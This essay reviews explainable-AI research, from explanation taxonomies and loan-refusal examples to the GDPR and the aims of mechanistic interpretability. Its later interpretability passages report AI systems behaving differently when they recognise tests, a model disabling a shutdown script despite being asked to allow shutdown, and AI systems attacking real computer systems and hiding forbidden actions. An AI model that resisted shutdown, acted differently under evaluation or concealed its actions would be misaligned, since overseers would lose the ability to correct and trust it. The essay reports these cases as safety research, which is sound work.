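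Few of the new schemes are organised by purpose. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) groups research by "overarching goals", which are to generate explanations with language models, to improve existing explanations with them, and to explain language models themselves. These goals describe what researchers do rather than what a recipient could do with the result. A 2026 review by Cai and colleagues comes closer because, according to Zhong, it concentrates on whether interpretability helps people to intervene in language models and improve them.

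*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) organises explanations by stages of a data analysis, from the original data to the quality of the finished model. It matches these to domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, and lists 112 questions they might ask. It describes who needs an explanation in more detail than the older taxonomies do, but people in the same group can have different purposes. A loan officer, who would count as a domain expert, might want to check one surprising refusal or decide whether to use the model at all.

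### Whether the disagreement matters

Speith partly accepts the argument that all this variety is harmless because different readers need different taxonomies. A researcher inventing a method wants to know how existing methods work, while a lender wants to know what explanations they would give its customers, so their taxonomies can reasonably differ.

Some taxonomies classify different things. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) separates taxonomies of methods from taxonomies of the explanations systems give and of what users want explained. It describes a survey in which 84 people expressed 315 needs for explanation in everyday software. The resulting categories include privacy and the user interface, and there is no reason for them to match a list of methods.

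But this defence doesn't excuse the contradictory labels for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, or the mistake of leaving local explanations out of the model-specific branch. These could mislead any reader, and newcomers are the least likely to notice. Speith recommends the mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover so many methods, but he also advises caution in using them. He did not test how much confusion the mixed taxonomies cause, or whether each type of taxonomy helps the readers he recommends it to.

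His advice on choosing a method for an application also assumes that people usually know what kind of explanation their users need. A lender may not know whether its refused applicants want to reapply or to complain. It could look up feature importance, surrogates and examples in a taxonomy of results and still have no basis for choosing among them.

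## Explanation profiles for different users and purposes

An explanation profile records what an explanation must provide for a given user, task and purpose, so that people can compare methods against it. For example, a lender that doesn't know what its refused applicants want from an explanation could find out and record it in a profile. "Explanation profile" isn't a standard term, but researchers have proposed most of what a profile contains under other names, such as roles, needs and questions.

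Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. On this definition, a list of SHAP values isn't an explanation until someone specifies who it is for and why that person wants it. Leue and colleagues also distinguish the context of an event from the context in which someone explains it. In their example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine and later reads a notification about it on his phone. A loan applicant may hear of her refusal in a branch, where an employee has a minute to explain it, or in a letter she can study at home.

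### Who is involved

The simplest way to describe a user is by their role. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines six roles that people can have around a machine-learning system, and uses a loan application as one example.

| Role | In the loan case | What this person may want |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's engineers, or an outside company | To improve the model |
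| Operator | Employees who deal with customers | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executor | Senior employees who decide how to use the scores | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To change the decision or challenge it |
| Data-subject | People whose records trained the model | To know how their data affect decisions about others |
| Examiner | A financial regulator or ombudsman | To audit the system or investigate a complaint |

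The list includes people a lender could easily overlook, such as a past borrower who asks the lender to delete her records and wants to know what difference that would make. Deleting them would not change a neural network until the lender retrained it, but it could immediately change the behaviour of a model that compares each new applicant directly with stored records.

Tomsett and colleagues also point out that people in different roles may want incompatible things. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may worry that she will use that knowledge to game the model. The roles are also sometimes hard to assign. The researchers disagreed among themselves about whether the executor is the doctor who uses a diagnostic system or the patient, who makes the final decision about treatment.

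Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use five groups instead: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They searched more than 100 publications for what each group wants and listed 29 aims, from accountability to verification. Where a publication didn't specify who had an aim, they assigned the aim to a group themselves, mostly by common sense.

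Their table also shows that researchers had rarely tested whether explanations achieve these aims. Of the 78 sources it lists as connecting explanations with trust, 67 did not investigate the connection empirically, two found evidence for it, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. A lender that took its applicants' needs from such a table would be relying on reasonable but mostly untested assumptions.

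### Separating knowledge from needs

Grouping people by role also hides differences between them. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that a doctor and a patient could both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, even though they know very different things about medicine and probably need different explanations. Roles can also tie needs to expertise without good reason. An auditor or an activist might want to examine a model as closely as the people who build it, though researchers tend to assume that detailed debugging tools are for the builders. Some aims are common to almost everyone. Langer and colleagues list trust as an aim of users and deployers, whereas Suresh and colleagues think nearly everyone involved will want to be able to trust the model.

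Sorting people from novice to expert has similar problems, because someone can be an expert in one respect and a novice in another. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what a person knows separately from what they need. They distinguish formal knowledge (textbook theories), instrumental knowledge (skill with tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience). Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting.

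Suppose the refused applicant teaches statistics. She is still a decision-subject, but her formal knowledge would let her read the table of contributions without help. She may also remember that one of the two missed payments was her bank's mistake, which is personal knowledge that nobody at the lender has. Describing her as a "non-expert" would leave out both kinds of knowledge.

Suresh and colleagues divide users' needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. An applicant's goal might be to get a loan, her objective to find out what to change before she reapplies, and her task to see how her score varies with income. If her goal were fair treatment instead, her objective might be to find grounds for a complaint and her task to see how her score varies with age. The two tasks are nearly the same, so one tool might serve both goals if it let her vary any input.

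Suresh and colleagues checked their framework by using it to describe 58 papers, and it worked consistently. This is good evidence that the vocabulary fits the literature, but the exercise could not show whether a lender using the framework would choose better explanations.

### Starting from the question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, represent needs as questions users might ask and sort them into nine categories. The table applies these categories to the lender's original formula, using invented questions and answers.

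| Category | Possible question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the lender score people? | Income and age raise the score, and missed payments lower it |
| Why | Why was my score so low? | Missed payments account for 3 of the 4.75 points between you and the reference applicant |
| Why not | Why didn't I get the loan? | Your score was 0.75 points too low |
| What if | What if I earned 35,000? | You would score −0.25, which is still too low |
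| How to be that | What would get me the loan? | 7,500 more income |
| How to still be this | How many payments could the reference applicant miss and still get the loan? | Two |
| Input | What data did the lender use to build the model? | Records of past loans |
| Output | What does the score decide? | The lender approves scores of 0 or more |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Its error rate on past loans kept out of training |

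Liao and colleagues then matched kinds of explanation to the questions they can answer. Local feature-importance methods such as LIME answer only "why". Counterfactual explanations can also answer "why not" and "how to be that". This matching gives a developer a reason to rule out LIME when applicants are asking how to get a loan, which the labels in the standard taxonomies did not.

The scheme is biased towards existing methods because Liao and colleagues deliberately began with questions that current algorithms could answer. They used these questions in interviews with 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM, and added users' questions that came up. The interviews give only indirect evidence of what users ask, because the participants were designers.

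A question such as "Why did you refuse me?" can be asked for different purposes, so a profile also needs to record what the person intends to do with the answer.

### Time, expertise and what is missing

Even people with the same question may need different amounts of detail. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several factors that might make seemingly different tasks require similar explanations. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and finding offensive posts on social media both involve a fairly quick decision about one case. A scientist looking for patterns in a large biological dataset may have days to study a model, and someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on an explanation. A short answer designed for a busy loan officer therefore may not suit a regulator.

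Expertise affects how people group information. A clinician may see several separate diagnoses as one familiar category, so an explanation that uses the category is easier for them to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that experts may even prefer a larger, more sophisticated model if it confirms facts they already know. A hospital ethicist might focus more narrowly on whether the decisions are ethical.

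Their remaining factor is the incompleteness of the problem, which can vary in degree. With self-driving cars, one person may be generally curious about how the car makes decisions. Another may want to check a list of specific sensor readings that could send it off the road. In between, someone may want assurance that the car drives safely in cities but be unable to list every situation that matters. A regulator's concern about young loan applicants could likewise range from general unease to a list of fifty suspicious refusals.

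Doshi-Velez and Kim present all of these factors as hypotheses. They recommend testing each one separately in experiments on simplified tasks, but report no such experiments. A lender could reasonably include users' available time and expertise in its explanation profiles, but it would have to find out for itself how much those factors matter.

### What a method can provide

To compare methods against a profile, the lender also needs a description of each method. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes a standard form with 36 properties under five headings. The last column shows what a developer might write about a method that searches for counterfactuals.

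| Heading | Number of properties | Possible entry for a counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Explains one output at a time |
| Operational | 10 | Recipient needs no knowledge of machine learning |
| Usability | 11 | Gives useful advice only if the recipient can make the change |
| Safety | 4 | May reveal the model's exact thresholds |
| Validation | 2 | Results of any user studies or synthetic experiments |

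Two of the operational properties are the explanation's intended audience and its function, so a completed sheet would at least show whom the method was designed for. Many of the usability properties come from research on how people explain things to each other. For instance, a bank might refuse a loan because the applicant already has three, when repaying any one of them would be enough to get it approved. Sokol and Flach note that people find it more natural to be told that the most recent loan was the reason.

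The properties can conflict. Telling the applicant that she needs exactly 7,500 more is useful to her, but it reveals the lender's threshold. Sokol and Flach suggest that a developer could hide exact values by using phrases such as "slightly more". This would protect the model but make the advice much less helpful, since she couldn't tell whether a small pay rise would be enough.

Explanations are expected to agree with what people already believe and yet contain something new. The right balance seems to depend on the purpose. An applicant may accept an explanation more readily if it fits her beliefs. An engineer looking for accidental patterns is likely to find the parts that don't fit her beliefs the most valuable.

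### Matching the two sides

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, come closest to the idea of an explanation profile. They argue that fact sheets mix a method's technical properties with the needs it might serve, which makes some entries too vague to use. "Privacy", for example, could mean hiding the model, certain inputs or other people's records. A general entry may not show whether the method suits a particular case, and an entry written for one case is of little use for others.

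So they keep two separate documents. An "ID card" records how a method works, including whether it approximates the model and whether repeated runs can give different results. A needs card records the business process, the person's background, the information they want and the limits on what the organisation can show them. The matching procedure then has four steps:

1. Researchers complete an ID card for each method, which others can reuse.
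2. An expert in explanation methods interviews the person who needs the explanation, using a questionnaire, and completes the needs card.
3. The expert compares the needs card with the ID cards and selects one or more methods.
4. The expert writes down the reasons for the choice and any needs or risks that it leaves unaddressed.

The procedure works quite well for an applicant who plans to reapply. One item in the questionnaire is whether she wants to know how to change the decision, and another is whether the suggested changes must be realistic. If she answers yes to both, the expert can exclude methods that only show which inputs contributed most and look for a counterfactual method that produces realistic cases.

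The third step is harder for other needs. One property can affect several needs, and one need may depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. Vermeire and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no general rule connecting needs with properties, and they leave the comparison to the expert's judgement in each case. Their paper describes work in progress, and they still planned to try the whole procedure on real cases and discuss the results with the people concerned.

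Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed replacing some of this judgement with data. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method helped people do the task. One cell might record how much a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, an algorithm could suggest methods for a new task, much as a shopping site suggests products. But filling each cell would require an experiment with people doing the real task, so the table would be very expensive to build.

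Organisations draw on their own experience to match explanation methods to users. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) describes how this worked in statistical projects at the European Central Bank, such as finding errors in a database of securities. It distinguishes data scientists, business experts, senior decision-makers and end users. According to the paper, senior decision-makers need estimates of the gains and risks of using the model more than explanations of individual outputs.

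Yet they suggest SHAP and LIME for both data scientists and business experts. Business experts may then need "an explanation of an explanation" in less technical language. Knowing the type of user therefore helped less with choosing a method than with deciding how to present the result.

Mougan and colleagues also use counterfactuals to help experts correct faulty data. If a model classifies a record as faulty, the counterfactual shows the expert the smallest feasible change to the data that would alter the classification. A bank customer who receives a counterfactual about her income would have to change her finances, whereas the expert only has to change a database entry.

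### Three answers to one refusal

Under the lender's original formula, any one of three changes would have led to approval: 7,500 more in income, one fewer missed payment, or being 40. The table compares these answers with three simple profiles.

| | Applying again | Contesting the refusal | Checking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Applicant | Applicant | Engineer |
| Question | What can I change? | Did my age count against me? | What patterns has the model learned? |
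| Cases to cover | Her own | Her own, perhaps with similar ones | Many |
| Inputs to include | Those she can change | All, especially age | All |
| 7,500 more income | Useful | Little use | Not enough |
| One missed payment fewer | Useful if the record is wrong | Useful if the record is wrong | Not enough |
| Being 40 | Useless | Most useful | Not enough |

The income answer gives the loan applicant a target, but the exact figure will soon be out of date. If she applies again at 26, the extra year adds 0.05 to her score and she needs only 7,000 more. If the lender has retrained its model by then, the old figure may be wrong altogether. Vermeire and colleagues ask in their questionnaire whether an explanation should stay the same when the model changes. For this applicant, the profile should probably specify how long the advice has to remain valid.

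An applicant who suspects age discrimination can do little with the income figure. The age answer shows her that the lender would have approved a 40-year-old with the same income and payment record. She can cite that in a complaint, though it doesn't prove the lender did anything wrong, since it may have been entitled to consider her age.

A program that leaves out age to give better advice also removes the evidence that the second applicant needs, which is the conflict between purposes that Freiesleben and König describe. They add that a different purpose may require different settings as well as a different method. For example, a lender could make age disappear from the attribution table by choosing a reference applicant of the same age, so someone investigating age discrimination should choose an older one.

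The conflict seems less serious when the explanations are short, because the lender could run the search twice and put both answers in one letter, with headings that state the purpose of each. The conflict is harder to avoid if the lender will send only one answer, or if it can choose which one to send. A lender that wanted to hide its use of age could send every refused applicant honest advice about income and never mention age.

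Even all three answers together would not be enough for the engineer. The neural network behaves like the formula but subtracts an extra point from people who earn under 35,000 and have missed a payment. With 7,500 more income, the refused applicant would earn 37,500 and avoid the extra penalty, so her score would be exactly 0, as it would be under the formula. The income counterfactual is therefore the same for both models, and an engineer who saw only that answer could not tell that the network has an extra rule.

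The other answers change. Under the network, removing one missed payment would leave her at −0.25, so she would have to remove both. She would also have to be 60 instead of 40. An engineer who compared these answers with the formula's would notice a difference, but would need to look at many applicants to work out what it was. The engineer's profile therefore requires a method that covers many cases and shows how inputs act together.

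### A purpose set by law

The law determines the purpose of explaining some automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

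The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at her score. The information she received also contradicted the result, because it showed her to have very good credit standing. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court appointed an expert to list what the firm should disclose. The list included her data, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also wanted CK to see other scores the firm had calculated by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that she could check its explanation.

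According to the Court of Justice, the right to this information exists mainly so that people can express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A lender that sent an applicant a file of network weights would therefore not meet it, even though Erasmus and colleagues would count the file as part of a correct explanation.

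The judgment partly fills in an explanation profile by specifying the user, the purpose and some requirements for the form. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness important, because a persuasive account that didn't match the firm's procedure would fall short. A letter that mentioned only income would be concise but would give an applicant who suspected age discrimination nothing to contest. The court also notes that the general right of access should enable people to check that the data about them are correct, which the answer about missed payments would help them do.

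CK's case shows why a concise explanation may not be enough. The Vienna court's expert wanted the formula disclosed so that someone could check whether the firm's account was true, but most people couldn't follow a complex formula. A profile for contesting a decision may therefore need two parts, a short account for the person affected and fuller evidence for someone who can check that account. According to the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets can limit what a firm has to disclose, but they should not lead it to withhold all information.

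### Whether tailoring helps

Matching explanations to people takes effort, so it matters whether differences between people have much effect. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) gave 149 people recruited online 20 minutes to review up to 100 comments that a model had classified as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, participants saw the ten most important words according to LIME, with a chart of their weights. They could correct the model's label or change the importance of a word.

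The researchers examined whether participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits were connected with four outcomes: how much they engaged with the explanations, how well they thought they understood the system, how well they did on a test about it, and how much they trusted it. Only age and openness to new ideas were reliably connected with any outcome, with older and more open participants doing slightly worse on the test. With the other traits held constant, being 20 years older was associated with scoring about 1.1 points lower out of 15. Age and the five personality traits together explained only about 11% of the variation in test scores.

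Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and they question whether personalising explanations by fine-grained traits is worthwhile. Their results support this for the kind of task they tested. But every participant saw the same type of explanation, so the study couldn't show whether a tailored version would have helped anyone. Few participants had much experience with AI, which would make an effect of expertise hard to detect, and all of them had the same task. The study therefore gives a lender a reason not to collect personality data from applicants, but it doesn't show that engineers and applicants should get the same explanation.

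In the same study, how well participants thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they did on the test (0.014, where 1 would be a perfect match). In interviews for building profiles, asking users whether an explanation suits them may therefore reveal very little about whether they have understood it.

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tailors its explanations to three user profiles, for machine-learning engineers, subject experts and non-technical users. For each case, the system runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which explains an output with a short rule. It then selects one of the three methods using numerical measures of quality, and a language model writes up the result in a style that suits the user's profile.

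These profiles are much less detailed than the ones in the loan table. They affect the wording, but the choice of method depends on the quality measures, not on the user's goal. A patient who wanted to contest a prediction and one who wanted to know how to change it would have the same profile. Neither could receive a counterfactual, because Corrales and colleagues had not yet added that kind of explanation.

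Corrales and colleagues tested the system on data about heart disease and thyroid cancer, using a language model to simulate the users. The average satisfaction scores for the three methods were between 3.7 and 4.1 out of 5, with SHAP slightly ahead, and differed little between profiles. Because the users were simulated, these scores are weak evidence about what engineers, doctors or patients would think, and the researchers plan to repeat the assessment with people. LIME did better than SHAP on the measures of faithfulness and stability, so even in this simulation the method with the highest satisfaction score was not the most accurate.

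*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) questions the aim of making separate explanations for separate audiences. It observes that a developer and a regulator can study the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. Measures such as faithfulness and stability don't resolve this, because they concern how the plot relates to the model, and the two readers have different questions. The paper proposes a single record of each decision that answers several legitimate questions, with each answer labeled. Where the answers support different conclusions, the record should show this.

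For the refused applicant, such a record might contain the income figure as advice, the age figure as possible grounds for a complaint, and the table of contributions, which would clearly identify the reference applicant. This would prevent the lender from giving customers one account and regulators another. It would also help an applicant who only thought of contesting the decision once she saw that her age had counted.

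A shared record doesn't remove the need for profiles, since someone still has to decide which questions are legitimate and what would answer them. The record would also be longer than a single answer, which could be a problem for people with little time. The lender might not want to show everyone the whole record, because the exact figures that help a regulator check the model could also help applicants game it.

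## The purpose of reverse-engineering neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's computations. Its explanations are mostly for researchers rather than loan applicants or regulators. These researchers can read every weight, run any experiment they like and spend months on one model, but they still disagree about what they should be able to do with the results.

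### Features, circuits and a definition

When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Researchers search these numbers for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses, such as an edge in a picture. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so a feature often corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a set of neurons and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. Some parts might detect edges, others might detect right angles, and a final part might check that there are four. A full explanation would state this procedure and show where in the network each step happens.

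Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions that its explanations must meet.

| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the network itself | Accounts of the larger system, such as those based on the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer |
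| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist | Convenient fictions that help people predict the network |
| Causal-mechanistic | It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps | Correlations, general laws and statements of what something is for |
| Falsifiable | Evidence could show it to be wrong | Accounts that would fit any result |

The third condition excludes the most. "Metals expand when heated" is a true law, but it doesn't describe how a metal rod gets longer. A mechanistic explanation would add that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which pushes them further apart.

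Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at every layer. LIME's formula for the refused loan fails this condition, because it can predict the network's scores near one applicant without matching any step inside the network. They therefore treat mechanistic interpretability as separate from post-hoc explanation, although both start from an already trained model.

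None of the four conditions refers to a purpose, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

### Understanding as the goal

Many researchers in the field have hoped to understand networks completely and expected practical uses to follow. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his team's work at Anthropic as laying a foundation, and its applications as hopes for the future.

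In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of completely understanding neural networks. He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. He compares understanding a network with using a debugger. A programmer can find a fault by printing one value at a time, but a debugger shows much more of what the program is doing and often exposes unnoticed mistaken assumptions. Similarly, knowing a model's mechanisms could help distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is hiding its aims.

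His other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety technique works, it may stop working without warning. People who do know have a better chance of judging whether it will work on the next system.

Gao agrees that researchers need to measure their progress, but he would measure it by how well they understand the model. One test replaces a feature's activations with those predicted from a written description of the feature, then checks whether the model performs worse. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests he knows of, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

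He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trained new models to have simple circuits, so the result doesn't show that anyone can explain existing models as simply.

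One reader objected that complete understanding is out of reach because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. A researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model to be certain about even a single behaviour.

### Starting from a problem

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a smaller task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives a measurable result. Success on this "proxy task" should indicate progress on the larger problem. The paper also advises trying the simplest methods first.

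The team gives several reasons for the change. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study safety problems that used to be hypothetical. Progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. Nanda also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

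The team's work on sparse autoencoders is an example of what the team thinks went wrong. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item will be a recognisable feature. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mainly trying to make the rewritten activations match the originals more closely. The match improved, but nobody knew how close it had to be for the features to be useful.

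Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The features also worked poorly for making models forget things. They were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders because the benefits didn't seem to justify the effort.

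Nanda and colleagues take their main example of success from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of a set of safety tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple technique.

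In another case, the team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This isn't mechanistic interpretability under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, but Nanda and colleagues say they don't mind what people call it.

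These cases show that simple methods can solve some important problems, but not that more ambitious research would fail. Nanda and colleagues accept that it might succeed with more time. They want more researchers to start from problems but don't ask the others to stop.

### The dispute over judging by use

Critics doubted the value of mechanistic work well before Google's team changed course. In *EIS II*, Casper (2023) drew on Krishnan's argument that interpretability is a means to other ends, and concluded that engineers should judge interpretability alongside every other tool for describing or fixing a model.

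Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure, in which a Google image model labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice finds the neurons that seem responsible and publishes five kinds of evidence for her account. When someone edits the model based on her account, it starts to label gorillas as people. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data contain very few images of Black people. He adds more and retrains the model, which mostly fixes the problem. Casper made up both outcomes, so the parable isn't evidence of which approach usually works better, but it does illustrate why a detailed explanation shouldn't get credit just for being detailed.

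Another critic in the AI safety community examined the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce the risks of AI and found most of them unconvincing. An opponent replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. The critic answered that this argument would justify any research, so people still have to look at the difficulties of each proposal. He later became somewhat more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, the technique Google's team would cut back on.

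Readers of Google's announcement made a similar objection, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do, because it is the work researchers enjoy most. They advise exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the findings are real.

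*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that judging research by its usefulness displaces the goal of understanding models. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but researchers compare the results with those of easier methods that don't look inside the model. A project survives if it beats those methods, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The reply's example is a technique that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but they can include thoughts that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which words.

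This warning partly applies to Google's team, which cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after other methods beat them on other tasks, even though they were good at discovery. But the result depends on which tasks researchers choose. Nanda and colleagues recommend one in which some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others, who don't know the goal, try to discover it. The second group could hardly succeed without learning something about the model. Google's team will even accept a correct prediction about a model as a proxy task, as long as understanding the phenomenon matters for safety. This is quite close to the position of Gao, who would also reward correct predictions but doesn't ask researchers to connect each one to a problem.

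### Priorities in late 2026

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction as Google. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, but had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

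One of his reasons is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, researchers will learn less from the method that was enough for Google's shutdown case, and they will have a practical reason to examine activations.

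Another reason to reverse-engineer neural networks is that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says such incidents need investigations into their causes and clear public accounts. Some of the people receiving these explanations won't be researchers, and they may need something different from a list of features.

Goodfire, an AI company that specialises in interpretability, has a different purpose. With *intentional design*, it wants to use interpretability to steer how models learn, instead of examining them only after training. OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who argued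 in October 2026 that neural networks may be easier to understand than people had thought. So some researchers still hope for far-reaching understanding, even though two of the largest teams no longer organise their work around it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers trying to find out how a network works usually assume that there is one correct answer. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to check a vast number of possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, trained to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Several procedures can compute this, including the two below.

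| Inputs A and B | Procedure 1: A or B | Procedure 1: not both | Procedure 2: A without B | Procedure 2: B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Procedure 1 outputs 1 when both of its steps are 1, and procedure 2 outputs 1 when either of its steps is 1. Their outputs are identical, so finding out which one the network uses would require examining its internals.

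Méloux and colleagues used two common methods to look for explanations. In one, they searched for circuits that still gave every correct output with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then listed every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that agreed with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The same set of activations can support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "yes" will conclude that the neuron computes "A or B", while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "A and B".

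In the other approach, the researchers began with a procedure and looked for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match, they replaced an internal value with its value for a different input, then checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They tried only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Most of the explanations from the two approaches contradict one another.

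Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each middle layer rose from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from procedures. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between a procedure and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem.

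These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run a complete search on a language model, so nobody knows how many explanations it has.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless maintain that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, an explanation that predicts a network's activations at every layer is probably close to what the network does. This is a good reason to take such an explanation seriously, but it doesn't show that no other explanation would predict the activations equally well. Their standard is stricter than the experiment's tests because it covers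 every layer rather than only a chosen circuit, so it might exclude many of the 45,543 readings. A complete list of the network's weights would meet this standard perfectly, but once researchers simplify the list enough for people to follow, several explanations may become possible again.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A method can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested so many places in the salmon's brain that some appeared, by chance, to respond to the photographs.

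*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by several of the researchers behind the "exclusive or" experiment, reports an equivalent result for neural networks. They gave the language model BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations still had a statistically significant correlation with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A simple classifier trained on the activations also told positive sentences from negative ones with some success.

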